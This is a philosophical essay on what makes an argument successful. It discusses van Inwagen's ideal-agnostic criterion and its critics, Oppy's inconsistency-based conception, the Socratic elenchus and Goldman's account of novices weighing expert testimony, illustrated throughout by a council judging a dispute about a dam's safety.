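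The agnostics are undecided about p, but van Inwagen draws them from our own time and culture, and they share its widely accepted beliefs. Some of those beliefs may be false, so a successful argument can have a false conclusion. As Hu explains, van Inwagen accepts that an argument for the infinity of space might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but fail today, when many scientists think space could be finite. The relativism objection to the actual-target test therefore still applies across periods and cultures, but Wiles's proof no longer fails for politicians merely because they can't follow it.

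### A test that every philosophical argument fails

Van Inwagen considers two stricter tests. One requires an argument to convince every sane, rational person. The other keeps the debate but removes the audience, so the argument has to convert an ideal opponent who starts out believing the opposite. He rejects both because he thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could pass either.

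He then concludes that no such argument passes his own test. Philosophers have long examined the well-known arguments in conditions he considers close enough to an ideal debate. If any of these arguments could win over ideal agnostics, he reasons, its conclusion would probably have more support among philosophers than any substantive thesis actually has.

Fischer and Tognazzini ask why van Inwagen rejects the other two tests because every argument fails them, yet keeps his own when every argument fails it too. They suggest that he might think his standard is right and philosophical arguments simply don't meet it. But then he needs another reason for calling the other tests too strict, and the only reason he gives is that nothing passes them. His verdict also makes the failure of the argument from evil less interesting, since on his account every other argument for a substantive philosophical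 thesis fails too.

Fischer and Tognazzini propose that an argument succeeds if it makes neutral agnostics more inclined to accept the conclusion, perhaps by some minimum amount, with the opponent still free to reply. This standard seems better suited to a judge who has to act. If ideal agnostics moved from 50% to 70% confidence that the dam is safe, the council would want to know, even though no agnostic had been convinced and the council should probably still move people out of the valley.

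Disagreement about an argument also may not show that it fails. Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, deny that disagreement among actual philosophers is a good reason to think no argument meets van Inwagen's standard. *Individualised Philosophical Success* (2021) rejects the more general assumption that successful philosophical arguments gain public recognition. Actual philosophers get tired and misread each other, and few start out neutral, so their disagreement is at best indirect evidence about what tireless, neutral people would conclude.

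In *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*, Alexander argues that the debaters must hold their views for reasons that aren't arguments. Suppose Norma denies that abstract objects exist, Ronald believes they do, and the agnostics remain undecided after hearing every argument. Norma and Ronald are as rational as the audience and have heard the same arguments, yet they still have opinions. If Norma had a further argument, she could present it. Van Inwagen could avoid this conclusion by making the debaters advocates who, like barristers, needn't believe their own side, because only the audience's reaction matters to the test.

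### Would ideal agnostics already know the answer?

Kelly and McGrath also argue that the criterion fails the very arguments that most deserve to pass. Hu sets out their reasoning in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Ideally rational people believe everything that follows logically from what they know.
2. A transparently valid argument from generally known premises to a substantive philosophical conclusion would be a perfect example of success.
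3. Ideally rational people know whatever is generally known.
4. They would therefore believe the conclusion of such an argument before anyone presented it.
5. An ideal agnostic about a claim is an ideally rational person with no opinion about it.
6. Nobody, then, can be an ideal agnostic about the conclusion of such an argument.
7. If an argument's conclusion has no ideal agnostics, the argument cannot succeed by van Inwagen's criterion.
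8. The criterion therefore fails a perfect example of success, so it is wrong.

Van Inwagen can't avoid the problem by supposing that the agnostics don't know the premises. If they didn't, the argument might not persuade them, and the criterion would still give the wrong answer.

Hu replies that step 1 is too strong. Someone can know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people put flowers on graves, yet never have drawn the trivial conclusion that people put reproductive organs on graves, because they have never considered the two facts together. Hu thinks ideal agnostics need only believe what follows from things they know *and consider together*. An argument can then convert them by getting them to consider its premises together for the first time.

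One rejoinder is that people with unlimited patience could go through every combination of known facts mechanically. If they knew just 1,000 facts, checking every combination of three would take more than five years at one per second, since there are about 166 million, but people with unlimited time could still finish. Hu therefore proposes that their unlimited time start only when the debate begins.

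This keeps the idea of ideal agnostics coherent, but once the debate has begun, they have all the time they need and could find a good argument for p by themselves while listening to a bad one. The criterion must therefore require that the proponent's own argument convince them.

Hu also considers a harder case, in which an argument is short and obviously valid, and ordinary people think about its premises together, but some fail to see what follows. Ideal agnostics would already have drawn the conclusion. Hu answers that people of normal ability would have too, and that only something other than logic, such as trust in the speaker, could persuade anyone who hadn't.

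This part of the reply doesn't work, because it is often easier to recognize a valid step than to find it. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and he is married. Many people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Anne is married, but they usually see the answer as soon as somebody goes through the two cases, without taking anyone's word for it. A philosophical argument could work in the same way, and it would fail van Inwagen's criterion because his agnostics wouldn't have needed it.

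He could fix this by asking the ideal audience whether the argument gives sufficient reason for its conclusion, instead of requiring the argument to change their minds.

### How convinced, and how many?

Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, arrives at a criterion of roughly this kind for different reasons. He points out that van Inwagen never says how strong an argument must be to convince the agnostics. Van Inwagen sometimes compares them to a criminal jury and mentions reasonable doubt, while elsewhere he asks whether a claim is probably false. Hanna distinguishes three standards of evidence:

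| Standard | What the argument must establish |
|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The conclusion is more likely true than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The conclusion is substantially more likely true than not |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A reasonable person could not reasonably doubt the conclusion, given the evidence presented |

An argument that leaves the agnostics 60% confident meets the first standard but fails the third, so whether they would be convinced depends on the standard chosen.

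Hanna first proposes that an argument succeeds if the audience in an ideal debate would conclude that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. For him, that is the weakest standard at which an argument could give people knowledge of its conclusion, assuming the conclusion is true. He doesn't settle which standard that is, but he leans towards something like the first or second.

One of his objections to the third is that arguments can give people knowledge without resolving widespread disagreement. Another is that very strict standards tend to undermine themselves. An argument that every successful argument must be beyond reasonable doubt would almost certainly not be beyond reasonable doubt itself. He says this creates only a presumption against strict standards.

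Hanna thinks the comparison with a criminal jury is misleading, because a jury decides whether to hold somebody criminally liable as well as what to believe, which justifies an unusually high standard. The council also has to act. Wrongly believing that the dam is safe could kill people, while wrongly believing that it is unsafe would waste money on repairs. So it makes sense for the council to demand more of the defender than of the critic, even though ideal agnostics with nothing at stake might treat them alike.

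Hanna's second change is to drop van Inwagen's assumption that ideal agnostics will all react in the same way, because equally intelligent and honest people may have different intuitions about a premise. His final criterion requires only that *enough* of the audience conclude that the argument meets the appropriate standard. He rejects unanimity and very large majorities as requirements, and leaves open whether winning over just a few would count as a limited success. He argues that it would be strange to call an argument defective because a few ideal thinkers reject it when many equally ideal thinkers accept it.

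Polling real experts is a poor way to find out what ideal experts would think. Hanna cites a survey in which 72.8% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists probably know the arguments better, but people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose that specialty. An outsider who wants to follow the experts has to decide which explanation matters more.

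### Knockdown arguments

The argument most likely to spare a judge these difficulties is one that nobody could rationally resist. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) considers four definitions of such an argument. The simplest is that all experts accept the argument's conclusion on the basis of its premises. Van Inwagen once thought that the case for Church's Thesis, a claim about what a mechanical procedure can compute, would convince every rational person. He changed his mind when he learned that the mathematician László Kalmár doubted the thesis. Ballantyne objects to the definition based on expert agreement because experts can unanimously accept a bad argument out of bias and can mistakenly reject a decisive one.

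His second definition concerns rationality instead of agreement: anyone who understood a knockdown argument would be irrational not to accept its conclusion. But suppose Claire understands such an argument and then comes to believe, with excellent reason though falsely, that she has accidentally eaten peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. She has good reason to doubt that she understood the argument, so she isn't irrational if she doesn't accept the conclusion. The third definition therefore excludes people who have reason to doubt their understanding. But it still counts weak arguments as knockdown, because rejecting even a weak argument for no reason is somewhat irrational. Under the fourth, which Ballantyne adopts as a working definition, anyone who understands the argument and has no reason to doubt that understanding must be *strongly* irrational not to accept the conclusion.

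Even knockdown arguments can have false conclusions. In the nineteenth century the best physicists agreed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous ether. The ether does not exist, but Ballantyne thinks these physicists plausibly had knockdown arguments for it, given what was known before Einstein.

Van Inwagen believes that geology has knockdown arguments and philosophy has none. Ballantyne replies that the two subjects are hard to separate in this way. If historians have established that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, they have also established that the world did not begin five minutes ago, which is a philosophical thesis. So an outsider can't tell from a dispute's subject whether anyone can settle it decisively.

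Claire's situation is unusual for her but normal for a non-expert judge. Even in ordinary circumstances, a councillor who listens to an hour of soil mechanics has good reason to doubt that she has understood it, so she could rationally remain undecided even if the defender gave her a knockdown argument.

### Predicting a debate that never happens

Nobody can watch van Inwagen's debate, so a judge who wants to use his criterion has to predict how it would go. As Hu describes it, van Inwagen's substitute is to look at what has happened to an argument's conclusion after well-informed, rational people have examined the argument for a long time. The argument is probably good if the conclusion has become much less controversial, and probably not if it remains highly controversial.

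The council could look into this, and it might help with general questions, such as whether engineers trust a particular way of measuring seepage. It helps less with the safety of this dam, because only two engineers have examined the dam closely, and they disagree.

The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* recommends that readers pretend to be ideal agnostics when they evaluate evidence, knowing that they will partly fail. That is good advice for people with a stake in the answer, but the council already has no opinion about the dam and badly wants to know the truth. It lacks the ideal agnostics' knowledge of the facts and ability to follow the engineering, and it can't acquire these by pretending.

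Suppose the defender argues that the dam is safe because the gauges show little seepage, and the critic replies that water may be flowing around them. If water does this fairly often, the reply is like Clarissa's trip to the hospital, and ideal agnostics would remain undecided. If it almost never does, the reply is like the secret twin, and they would dismiss it. The councillors can understand both engineers and still not know which example the reply resembles, because that depends on how water behaves in dams.

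As an invented example, suppose ideal agnostics would accept 90% of engineers' arguments for true conclusions and 5% of their arguments for false ones. If the council could watch the debate, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 18 and would raise the council's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to about 95%. If the council instead has to predict the result, and is right 60% of the time whichever way the debate would go, it will predict a pass for 58% of the arguments for true conclusions and 41% of the arguments for false ones. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.4, and a predicted pass raises the council's confidence from 50% to only about 59%.

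Imagining a better audience would barely help. Even if the agnostics accepted every argument for a true conclusion and none for a false one, a council that predicted their responses correctly 60% of the time would reach a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

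## Is it enough to show that the opponent's views are inconsistent?

The council has little chance of predicting what ideal agnostics would make of an argument about seepage. It may have a better chance of noticing that an engineer has made two inconsistent claims. Under the inconsistency test, an argument succeeds if it exposes such a conflict, even if the engineer won't admit it and the audience doesn't care.

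### Socrates and Meletus

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) calls Socrates' version of this method the elenchus, a Greek word for "putting to the test" or "refutation". Somebody states a thesis that he claims to know. Socrates questions him until he has agreed to several further claims, then shows that these conflict with the thesis.

At his trial in Plato's *Apology*, Socrates cross-examines Meletus, one of his accusers. Meletus says that Socrates believes in no gods at all, but his indictment accuses Socrates of introducing new spiritual beings. Under questioning, Meletus agrees that spirits are either gods or children of gods. Someone who believes in spirits therefore believes in gods, so Meletus has contradicted himself.

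This argument targets Meletus, but the judge is a jury of about 500 Athenians, which convicted Socrates. The argument shows that Meletus's views are inconsistent but does little for Socrates' defence. Meletus only has to withdraw his remark about atheism, and he can keep the written charge that Socrates rejected the *city's* gods and introduced new ones.

The classicist Gregory Vlastos turned this limitation into a general problem. Socrates often claims to have proved a thesis false. As Potter explains in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, Vlastos pointed out that Socrates would be right if he derived the contradiction from the thesis alone, since a claim that leads to a contradiction by itself must be false. But Socrates also relies on other claims his partner agreed to along the way, so he has proved only that the thesis and those claims aren't all true. The thesis could be true and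 one of the other claims false.

*The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003) therefore focuses on how Socrates and his partner are justified in thinking that the added claims are true. If they are justified, they can reject the thesis; otherwise, they know only that the thesis and the added claims can't all be true.

Vlastos himself answered that Socrates made a large assumption, that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. If so, a patient questioner can always find a contradiction, though the person could still respond by dropping the true beliefs. We shouldn't assume the same of beliefs about dams, because an engineer whose gauge has been stuck for years may have no true belief that contradicts her false one.

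### Locke's warning and Johnstone's thesis

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described how one can "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", a method already known as *argumentum ad hominem*. Today people mostly use "ad hominem" for attacks on an opponent's character. Locke thought that only arguments from the foundations of knowledge or probability instruct anyone, and he observed that if you show me I am wrong, it doesn't follow that you are right.

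From the 1950s on, the American philosopher Henry W. Johnstone Jr. argued that every valid philosophical argument is ad hominem in Locke's sense. A philosophical position partly determines what its holder will count as evidence, so a critic who brings in outside facts can expect the holder to reinterpret or dismiss them. The holder can't dismiss her own principles so easily. One of Johnstone's examples was the claim that only ordinary language is correct. Citing physics against someone who believes this is no use, because she will say that physicists misuse words. But she has a problem if she can't state or defend her claim without using words in an unusual way herself.

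Johnstone's thesis describes criticism well, but philosophers also build positions. An argument for a new position may have no opponent whose principles it could start from. Tying the validity of a refutation to the person refuted is also a little misleading, because if three claims conflict, they conflict for everyone, including people who believe none of them.

### Oppy's conception of a good argument

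Graham Oppy defends the test in "Good Argument" (2023), having dropped his earlier demand that an argument persuade every reasonable doubter. He was already dissatisfied with ordinary philosophical arguments in 2015, when he described a standard kind of paper about God's existence in an article quoted in Békefi's *Oppy on arguments and worldviews* (2023). In such a paper, the author states an argument, defends the premises because they seem reasonable, answers objections and declares the argument good. Oppy wrote, "No paper that conforms to this format should ever see the light of day."

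Oppy opposes a very common view. His project description, *Good Arguing*, offers the working hypothesis that people in almost every discipline think a good argument is one whose premises appropriately support its conclusion. Many also require the premises to be, for instance, true, known or acceptable. People who think this way picture the arguer as *asserting* the premises and offering them as reasons.

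Against this picture Oppy uses the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. Grice thought that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant and speak clearly. Now take an arguer facing a target who denies the conclusion. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose the target already accepts a premise. Asserting it then gives the target no information.
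2. Suppose instead that the target rejects the premise. Asserting it then just adds another disagreement to the first, and the target still has no reason to accept the conclusion.
3. Either way, the assertion does nothing useful in the conversation.
4. So the premises of a good argument aren't things the arguer asserts. They are things the target already accepts, which the arguer sets side by side.

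If the target accepts all the premises and also denies the conclusion, then the denial belongs on the list too. This gives Oppy his standard form:

*A*₁, ..., *A*ₙ, therefore absurdity.

"Absurdity" here is a logician's term for a contradiction. Suppose the critic of the dam accepts that dams with thirty years of steady readings are safe and that this dam has had such readings, but says that this dam isn't safe. In the usual form, the defender argues from the first two claims to the conclusion that the dam is safe. In Oppy's form, the defender lists all three claims and concludes that they can't all be true. The logic is the same, but the usual form suggests that the critic should give up the third claim, while Oppy's form leaves open which one to give up.

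When an argument aims to show that an opponent's views are inconsistent, its premises don't need most of the qualities people usually look for. The arguer needn't believe them, and if the argument works, they can't all be true. Oppy requires only that the absurdity follow from the premises and that the opponent actually hold them. Neither requirement depends on how the opponent reacts, so it doesn't matter whether the opponent is stubborn, lazy or polite.

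His example of a plainly good argument is one that Bertrand Russell sent to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1902. Frege was trying to derive arithmetic from a few logical laws, and his laws implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Russell asked about the collection of all collections that aren't members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. The argument has both virtues, because the contradiction follows from the laws and Frege had endorsed those laws in print. Russell didn't have to assert anything about collections that Frege doubted.

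The problem of the many is less tidy. Most people would accept all of the following about a cloud on an otherwise clear day:

- There is exactly one cloud in the sky.
- That cloud is a particular collection of water droplets.
- If one collection of droplets is a cloud, so are the countless others that differ from it by a droplet or two at the edge.

These three claims can't all be true, because the third implies that if there is one cloud, there are millions. Philosophers have tried denying each claim, and some have concluded that there are no clouds. Decades later, they still disagree about which response is best. This disagreement would count against any argument for a particular solution by van Inwagen's criterion. But the argument that the three claims conflict is good by Oppy's criterion, and people can agree that it is good while disagreeing about how to resolve the conflict.

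### Which belief should go?

It is possible to see exactly how much a single refutation achieves. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), Handfield, Garcia and colleagues model a debate as a set of positions. Each position says of every disputed proposition whether it is true or false, and arguments remove positions from the set. With two propositions there are four positions. Let *p* be "the gauges work" and *q* be "seepage is within limits". The argument "*p*, therefore *q*" does this:

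| The gauges work (*p*) | Seepage is within limits (*q*) | After "*p*, therefore *q*" |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Remains |
| True | False | Removed |
| False | True | Remains |
| False | False | Remains |

The argument rules out only the view that the gauges are trustworthy and seepage is still excessive. Someone who distrusts the gauges can still hold any view about seepage.

Suppose the gauges work and seepage is within limits. The argument refutes a critic who accepts the gauges but thinks there is too much seepage, but not a critic who denies both claims and so is wrong about more.

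Handfield and colleagues assume that refuted debaters change as few opinions as they can, and she has two ways to become consistent by changing just one. She can accept that seepage is within limits, which makes her right about both propositions, or stop trusting the gauges, which makes her wrong about both.

By leaving a position that is certainly wrong, she still gains a little on average. If the three remaining positions are equally likely to be the truth, her old position got a third of the answers right on average. If she now picks one of the two escapes at random, she will get half of them right on average, but she would do equally well by tossing a coin for each proposition.

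MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the elenchus advise that when our beliefs conflict, we should give up whichever seems weakest and be ready to find out later that we gave up the wrong one. For example, we might believe that Jones is the best chess player in town, that the best player always wins, and that Jones lost to Smith last night. The choice here is easy, since good players sometimes lose. It was much harder for Frege, who decided that the trouble lay in his fifth law and added a weakened version in an appendix. Later logicians showed that the weakened version also led to a contradiction.

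The advice is also of limited use to a non-expert judge. Such a judge can know that the best player sometimes loses without being an expert in chess, but would need some knowledge of gauges and seepage to tell whether an engineer's belief about gauges is weaker than her belief about seepage.

In the model, refuting an opponent repeatedly makes a big difference. Handfield and colleagues call a strategy "bold" if, for example, the debater argues from things the opponent believes to something the opponent disbelieves, which is very close to what Oppy recommends. Debates with at least one bold debater tended to leave people with the most accurate beliefs, because repeated refutations eventually ruled out most of the false positions.

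This result depends on nobody accepting an argument that rules out the *true* position. In a version of the model where debaters sometimes make that mistake, less argumentative strategies did better in long debates. The mistake would be easy to make at the dam hearing. The step from "the gauges work" to "seepage is within limits" relies not just on logic but on what the gauges read and where they are, which the council can't assess. Oppy's conception would require the missing step to be listed as a premise and the target to accept it.

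### Whose beliefs are they?

The requirement that the opponent really believe the premises is stricter than it looks, because statements that seem to contradict each other may express consistent beliefs. The defender of the dam has said that seepage is within limits and that it exceeds them. She may have meant that it is within the legal limit but above the level at which her firm starts monthly inspections, or one remark may have been about August and the other about March. In either case she spoke carelessly, but her beliefs about the dam are consistent, so an argument that attributes inconsistent beliefs to her fails.

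Socrates asked the other person to agree to each premise, which is a good but imperfect safeguard. People agree to things under questioning because they don't see what difference it makes, and someone who does see where the questions are leading can refuse to agree to anything.

Views are harder to attribute to a group than to one person. Suppose three engineers write a joint report and decide each finding by majority vote. They all agree that the dam is safe if and only if its design is sound and its gauges work.

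| | Design is sound | Gauges work | Dam is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The report is inconsistent, even though each engineer who wrote it has consistent views. A critic can therefore refute the report, but would be wrong to say that any of the engineers believes a contradiction.

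### When it is reasonable to be inconsistent

Suppose a historian publishes a book of 100 claims, each of which she has checked carefully and believes. Every book of this kind has had some mistakes, so in the preface she apologizes for those that no doubt remain. She now has 101 beliefs that can't all be true, since the last is that at least one of the others is false. The logician David Makinson described this case in 1965 and called it the paradox of the preface.

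The historian is being sensible. If she is 99% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. She would be foolish to leave out the apology or to stop believing any claim that she has good reason to think is 99% likely.

An argument that takes her 101 beliefs as premises and derives a contradiction has both of Oppy's virtues, because the contradiction follows from the premises and she believes all of them. Yet she has no reason to change her beliefs. So an argument can pass the test without showing that its target has made any mistake in reasoning.

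A contradiction between two or three confident claims always shows that something is wrong with how sure the person is, but a contradiction spread over a hundred claims may not. If *n* claims can't all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are true, so the probabilities that a consistent person gives them can't add up to more than *n* − 1. For two claims the limit is 1, so nobody can sensibly be more than 50% sure of each. For three it is 2, so nobody can sensibly be more than about 67% sure of each. For the historian's 101 beliefs the limit is 100, and her probabilities add up to 99 + 0.63, which is just under it.

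Oppy's conception can take account of this because it covers more than logical contradiction. An argument can also succeed by showing that the target's views are probabilistically inconsistent, meaning that the target's degrees of confidence break the rules of probability. The historian's degrees of confidence follow those rules, so she isn't inconsistent in this sense. She would be if she were 99% sure of each claim and also 99.5% sure that all 100 are true, because the whole book can't be more likely to be true than any single claim in it.

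The extension also covers explanatory inconsistency. Suppose the critic agrees that sound foundations are by far the best explanation for thirty years of steady readings, and that people should normally believe the best explanation. The critic still denies that the foundations are sound, but offers no reason for making an exception. These claims could all be true, because the best explanation is sometimes wrong. But they fit together badly, and an argument that points this out gives the critic an objection to answer.

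The probabilistic version also helps when the council has no opinion about the dam. Such a council doesn't deny that the dam is safe, so on the purely logical version, an argument that it is safe can't expose a contradiction in what the council believes. But suppose the councillors are 99% sure of each of two premises that together imply that the dam is safe. They must then be at least 98% sure that it is safe, and if they say 50% they are inconsistent. This only works for premises that the councillors already have a firm view about, and they don't have one about the premises in dispute at the hearing.

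### Consistent and wrong

Somebody can be wrong about almost everything without contradicting himself. A person who believes that the earth is flat can keep his beliefs consistent by saying that the photographs are fakes, that pilots are lying and that his own instruments are faulty, so checking his views for inconsistency would not expose his error.

This would be harmless if all the beliefs in a consistent set were true, as in the bold coherence theory described in *Plato's Philosopher*, Donald Davidson's essay in the London Review of Books. Removing contradictions would then eventually leave only truths. But two people can each have consistent beliefs and still disagree about whether the dam is safe, and they can't both be right. Most people also think that whether the dam is safe depends on the dam itself rather than on whether someone's beliefs are consistent.

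The test also rewards people for saying very little. An engineer who answers forty questions in detail has far more chances to contradict herself than one who answers four questions vaguely. If the council counts contradictions, it may trust the less helpful engineer.

Oppy doesn't claim that consistency is enough for truth. According to Békefi's account of Oppy's earlier writings, a person deciding about a controversial claim should develop the best overall worldview that includes the claim and the best one that denies it. They must revise any worldview that contradicts itself, then compare the ones that are left, looking for the best balance between assuming little and explaining a lot. Arguments are used to check for contradictions, and the comparison is a matter of judgement.

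Békefi thinks this account is self-defeating. He reads Oppy as committed to the principles that only reasons that point towards the truth can justify a belief, and that a philosophical belief is justified only by the judgement that a worldview containing it beats its rivals. Békefi then asks what justifies that judgement. If the justification requires a further worldview, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. If the worldview itself contains the judgement that it is best, the justification is circular, and rival worldviews can each contain the same judgement about themselves. Békefi concludes that, by Oppy's own principles, no philosophical belief is justified.

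His solution is foundationalism, the position that some beliefs can be justified without support from other beliefs. If a councillor walks below the dam and sees muddy water coming out of the embankment, the sight of the water justifies her belief, and she doesn't have to compare worldviews. An argument that starts from such a belief has an advantage over one that starts from a premise that merely fits the arguer's other beliefs.

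Oppy's conception of argument could be right even if this criticism refutes his account of justified belief. The councillor may believe that the water is muddy because she looked, and an argument can then show that this belief conflicts with her belief that the dam is in perfect condition. Foundationalism even helps her decide which belief to give up, since she has better grounds for the one she got by looking. Békefi claims only that foundationalism allows arguments to do more in principle. He adds that we still need to explain why philosophical arguments so rarely settle anything in practice.

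### Do arguments have other jobs?

Cosmological arguments infer that God exists from very general facts about the world, such as the fact that things have causes. Oppy dismisses them because they don't persuade reasonable people who don't already believe in God. In *Are Cosmological Arguments Good Arguments?*, Reichenbach (2022) replies that whether an argument is good and whether it persuades opponents are separate questions, and accuses Oppy of treating persuasion as the only value of arguments.

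He describes two other uses. One is to understand better what you already believe. The medieval philosopher Anselm put his famous argument for God's existence inside a prayer, and originally titled the work "Faith Seeking Understanding". He already believed the conclusion, and hoped the argument would help him see more clearly what he believed. The other use is to justify a belief. A person may believe something *because* of an argument and be right to do so, whether or not it convinces anybody else.

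Reichenbach replaces persuasion with three conditions for a good deductive argument. The argument must be sound, the person it is good for must have good reason to think it sound, and it must advance that person's knowledge. The third condition means that the premises are easier to know than the conclusion and that the person doesn't believe them only because of the conclusion.

Reichenbach was writing about Oppy's earlier work, and his main criticism doesn't apply to the 2023 conception, on which an argument can be good even if it persuades nobody. The point about understanding doesn't seriously challenge Oppy's view either, because working out what follows from one's beliefs is a good way to understand them, and Oppy had already mentioned this as a possible benefit.

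Justification is harder to deal with. Oppy's reply, as Reichenbach reports it, is that anyone can derive a belief from their other beliefs, however badly justified they all are, so a derivation alone doesn't justify anything. That is true, but Reichenbach's third condition is meant to exclude such cases. Suppose an engineer calculates from measurements she trusts that a spillway can handle the largest expected flood. She had no opinion before and nobody disputes the matter, but she now has a justified belief. Oppy could say that she has made an inference rather than given an argument. But then the council will want to hear good inferences as well as good arguments, because refuting a critic doesn't give it a reason to think that the dam will hold.

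Reichenbach also asks whether Oppy's theory of good arguments meets its own standard, given that Reichenbach and others remain unpersuaded. This was a serious question for the earlier standard, as Craig also noticed, but it is less serious for the inconsistency test. Many philosophers accept Grice's maxims and also think of premises as things that arguers assert. If the steps set out above are right, these views conflict, and Oppy's case is a good argument by his own standard. These philosophers can still respond by giving up one of Grice's maxims.

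### If everything is agreed, what is left to argue?

The logician Erik Krabbe's *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (2006) raises a puzzle about every theory on which arguments start from shared premises. The paper is about pragma-dialectics, which describes an ideal discussion in four stages: the two sides make their disagreement explicit, agree on rules and starting points, argue, and draw a conclusion. Krabbe observes that once they have agreed on which premises and kinds of inference to allow, it is already determined whether anyone can give an acceptable argument for the disputed claim. Hardly anything seems left for the arguing stage. He calls this the fixity problem.

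Popa (2024), in *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the listener has already accepted the premises, the speaker only reminds her of what she thinks. If she hasn't, the speaker assumes something she disputes, which is close to begging the question. Either way, the argument doesn't convince her.

Krabbe's solution is to let people concede new premises during the discussion instead of settling them all in advance. Socrates worked this way. The method also suits Oppy's conception, because a claim counts as one of the target's views as soon as the target sincerely accepts it.

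Popa prefers to convince opponents with evidence. In his example, Mary thinks a party is a great success and John doesn't. They find that they agree on a criterion, that a party is a success if and only if it has at least ten guests, so they count the guests. When John sees the tenth guest, he has to change his mind, and Mary doesn't need to say anything. Agreeing on the criterion didn't settle the matter beforehand, because they still disagreed about what the count would show. Two engineers could do the same by agreeing, before taking a measurement, how much seepage would make the dam unsafe.

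Another, more direct reply is that premises can determine an answer without anybody knowing it. Frege had published the first volume of his system nine years before Russell wrote to him. He had accepted every premise of Russell's argument all that time, but the conclusion still came as a terrible surprise, so it would be odd to say that Russell had reminded him of something he already knew.

This reply works best where the reasoning is difficult. Békefi reports Oppy's observation that philosophers' arguments are rarely as complex as mathematical proofs. They usually have a handful of premises and a few simple steps, so an able opponent who accepted all the premises would probably have noticed the conflict already. Oppy therefore thinks it unlikely that a short argument will expose a contradiction in a position that able people have been refining for centuries, and that if one did, they could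 probably repair the position without abandoning its main claims. A critic has a much better chance of finding a contradiction in what an engineer says at a public hearing, because she hasn't had centuries to refine her answers.

### What a contradiction shows about the dam

Suppose the defender says in the morning that seepage is within limits and in the afternoon that it exceeds them. When the critic asks, she confirms that she meant the same limits and the same month. At least one of her statements is false, and the critic's argument for this has both of Oppy's virtues.

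The contradiction doesn't show that the dam will fail. If the afternoon statement was false, seepage is within limits and her case for the dam is as strong as it was before. If the morning statement was false, the council still has to find out whether her verdict depended on it, since she may have been relying mainly on the foundations. Even if she has lost her whole case, the dam may be safe for reasons she didn't mention. The critic may have been consistent, but he hasn't yet given the council any reason to believe his own account.

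The contradiction may still be evidence about the defender's reliability. Suppose that engineers who are wrong about a dam contradict themselves in 40% of hearings, and engineers who are right do so in 20%. A contradiction is then twice as likely if the defender is wrong, so a council that was 50% confident that the dam is safe should lower its confidence to about 33%. If engineers contradict themselves mainly because they are tired or nervous, the two rates will be nearly the same and the council's confidence should hardly change.

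The council can learn more from the refutation by asking the defender which statement she withdraws and whether her verdict changes. If she says her verdict never depended on seepage, the dispute moves to the foundations. If she says it did and withdraws the morning statement, she no longer has a case for safety, and the council has learned this without assessing the engineering.

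## What can a judge without expertise check?

The councillors only had to remember what the defender had said and ask a follow-up question to catch her contradicting herself. Most of what two disagreeing engineers tell them will be harder to check. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have studied how much use a non-expert can make of these harder claims, and some think almost none.

### Goldman's novice

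In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert more than another when the two disagree. The layperson, whom Goldman calls a novice, has to decide without first becoming an expert. Scientists often assess a colleague by comparing her claims with what they already know. A novice can't do this, because he either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them.

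Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric and exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the experts' field, and a novice can't tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. "The clay core is intact" is esoteric for a councillor, even if she knows what the words mean. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, so a novice may be able to check it. "The last inspection was in May" is exoteric, because the councillor can look at the inspection log.

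A novice has *direct* justification for an expert's conclusion if he is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion, much as Feldman requires. This is hard to get when the experts dispute both the premises and how well they support the conclusion. For *indirect* justification, the novice relies on how the experts argue instead of the premises. He infers that one of them knows more, and therefore that her conclusion is more likely to be true. Suppose the defender has an apparent rebuttal for everything the critic says, and the critic never rebuts the defender. Goldman thinks that a novice who can't assess any of these rebuttals may still reasonably take the pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the defender knows more.

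Either inference can go wrong, so the conclusion is weaker than it may feel. If the council is 70% sure that the engineer who argued better knows more, and the more knowledgeable engineer is right in 80% of such disputes, the chance that the better arguer is right is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

| Source of evidence | What the council could look at |
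|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | How each engineer answers the other |
| Agreement from other experts | How many other engineers take each side |
| Appraisals of the experts by other experts | Degrees, licences and professional reputation |
| Interests and biases | Who pays each engineer |
| Track records | How often each engineer has been right before |

### When fluency can be trained

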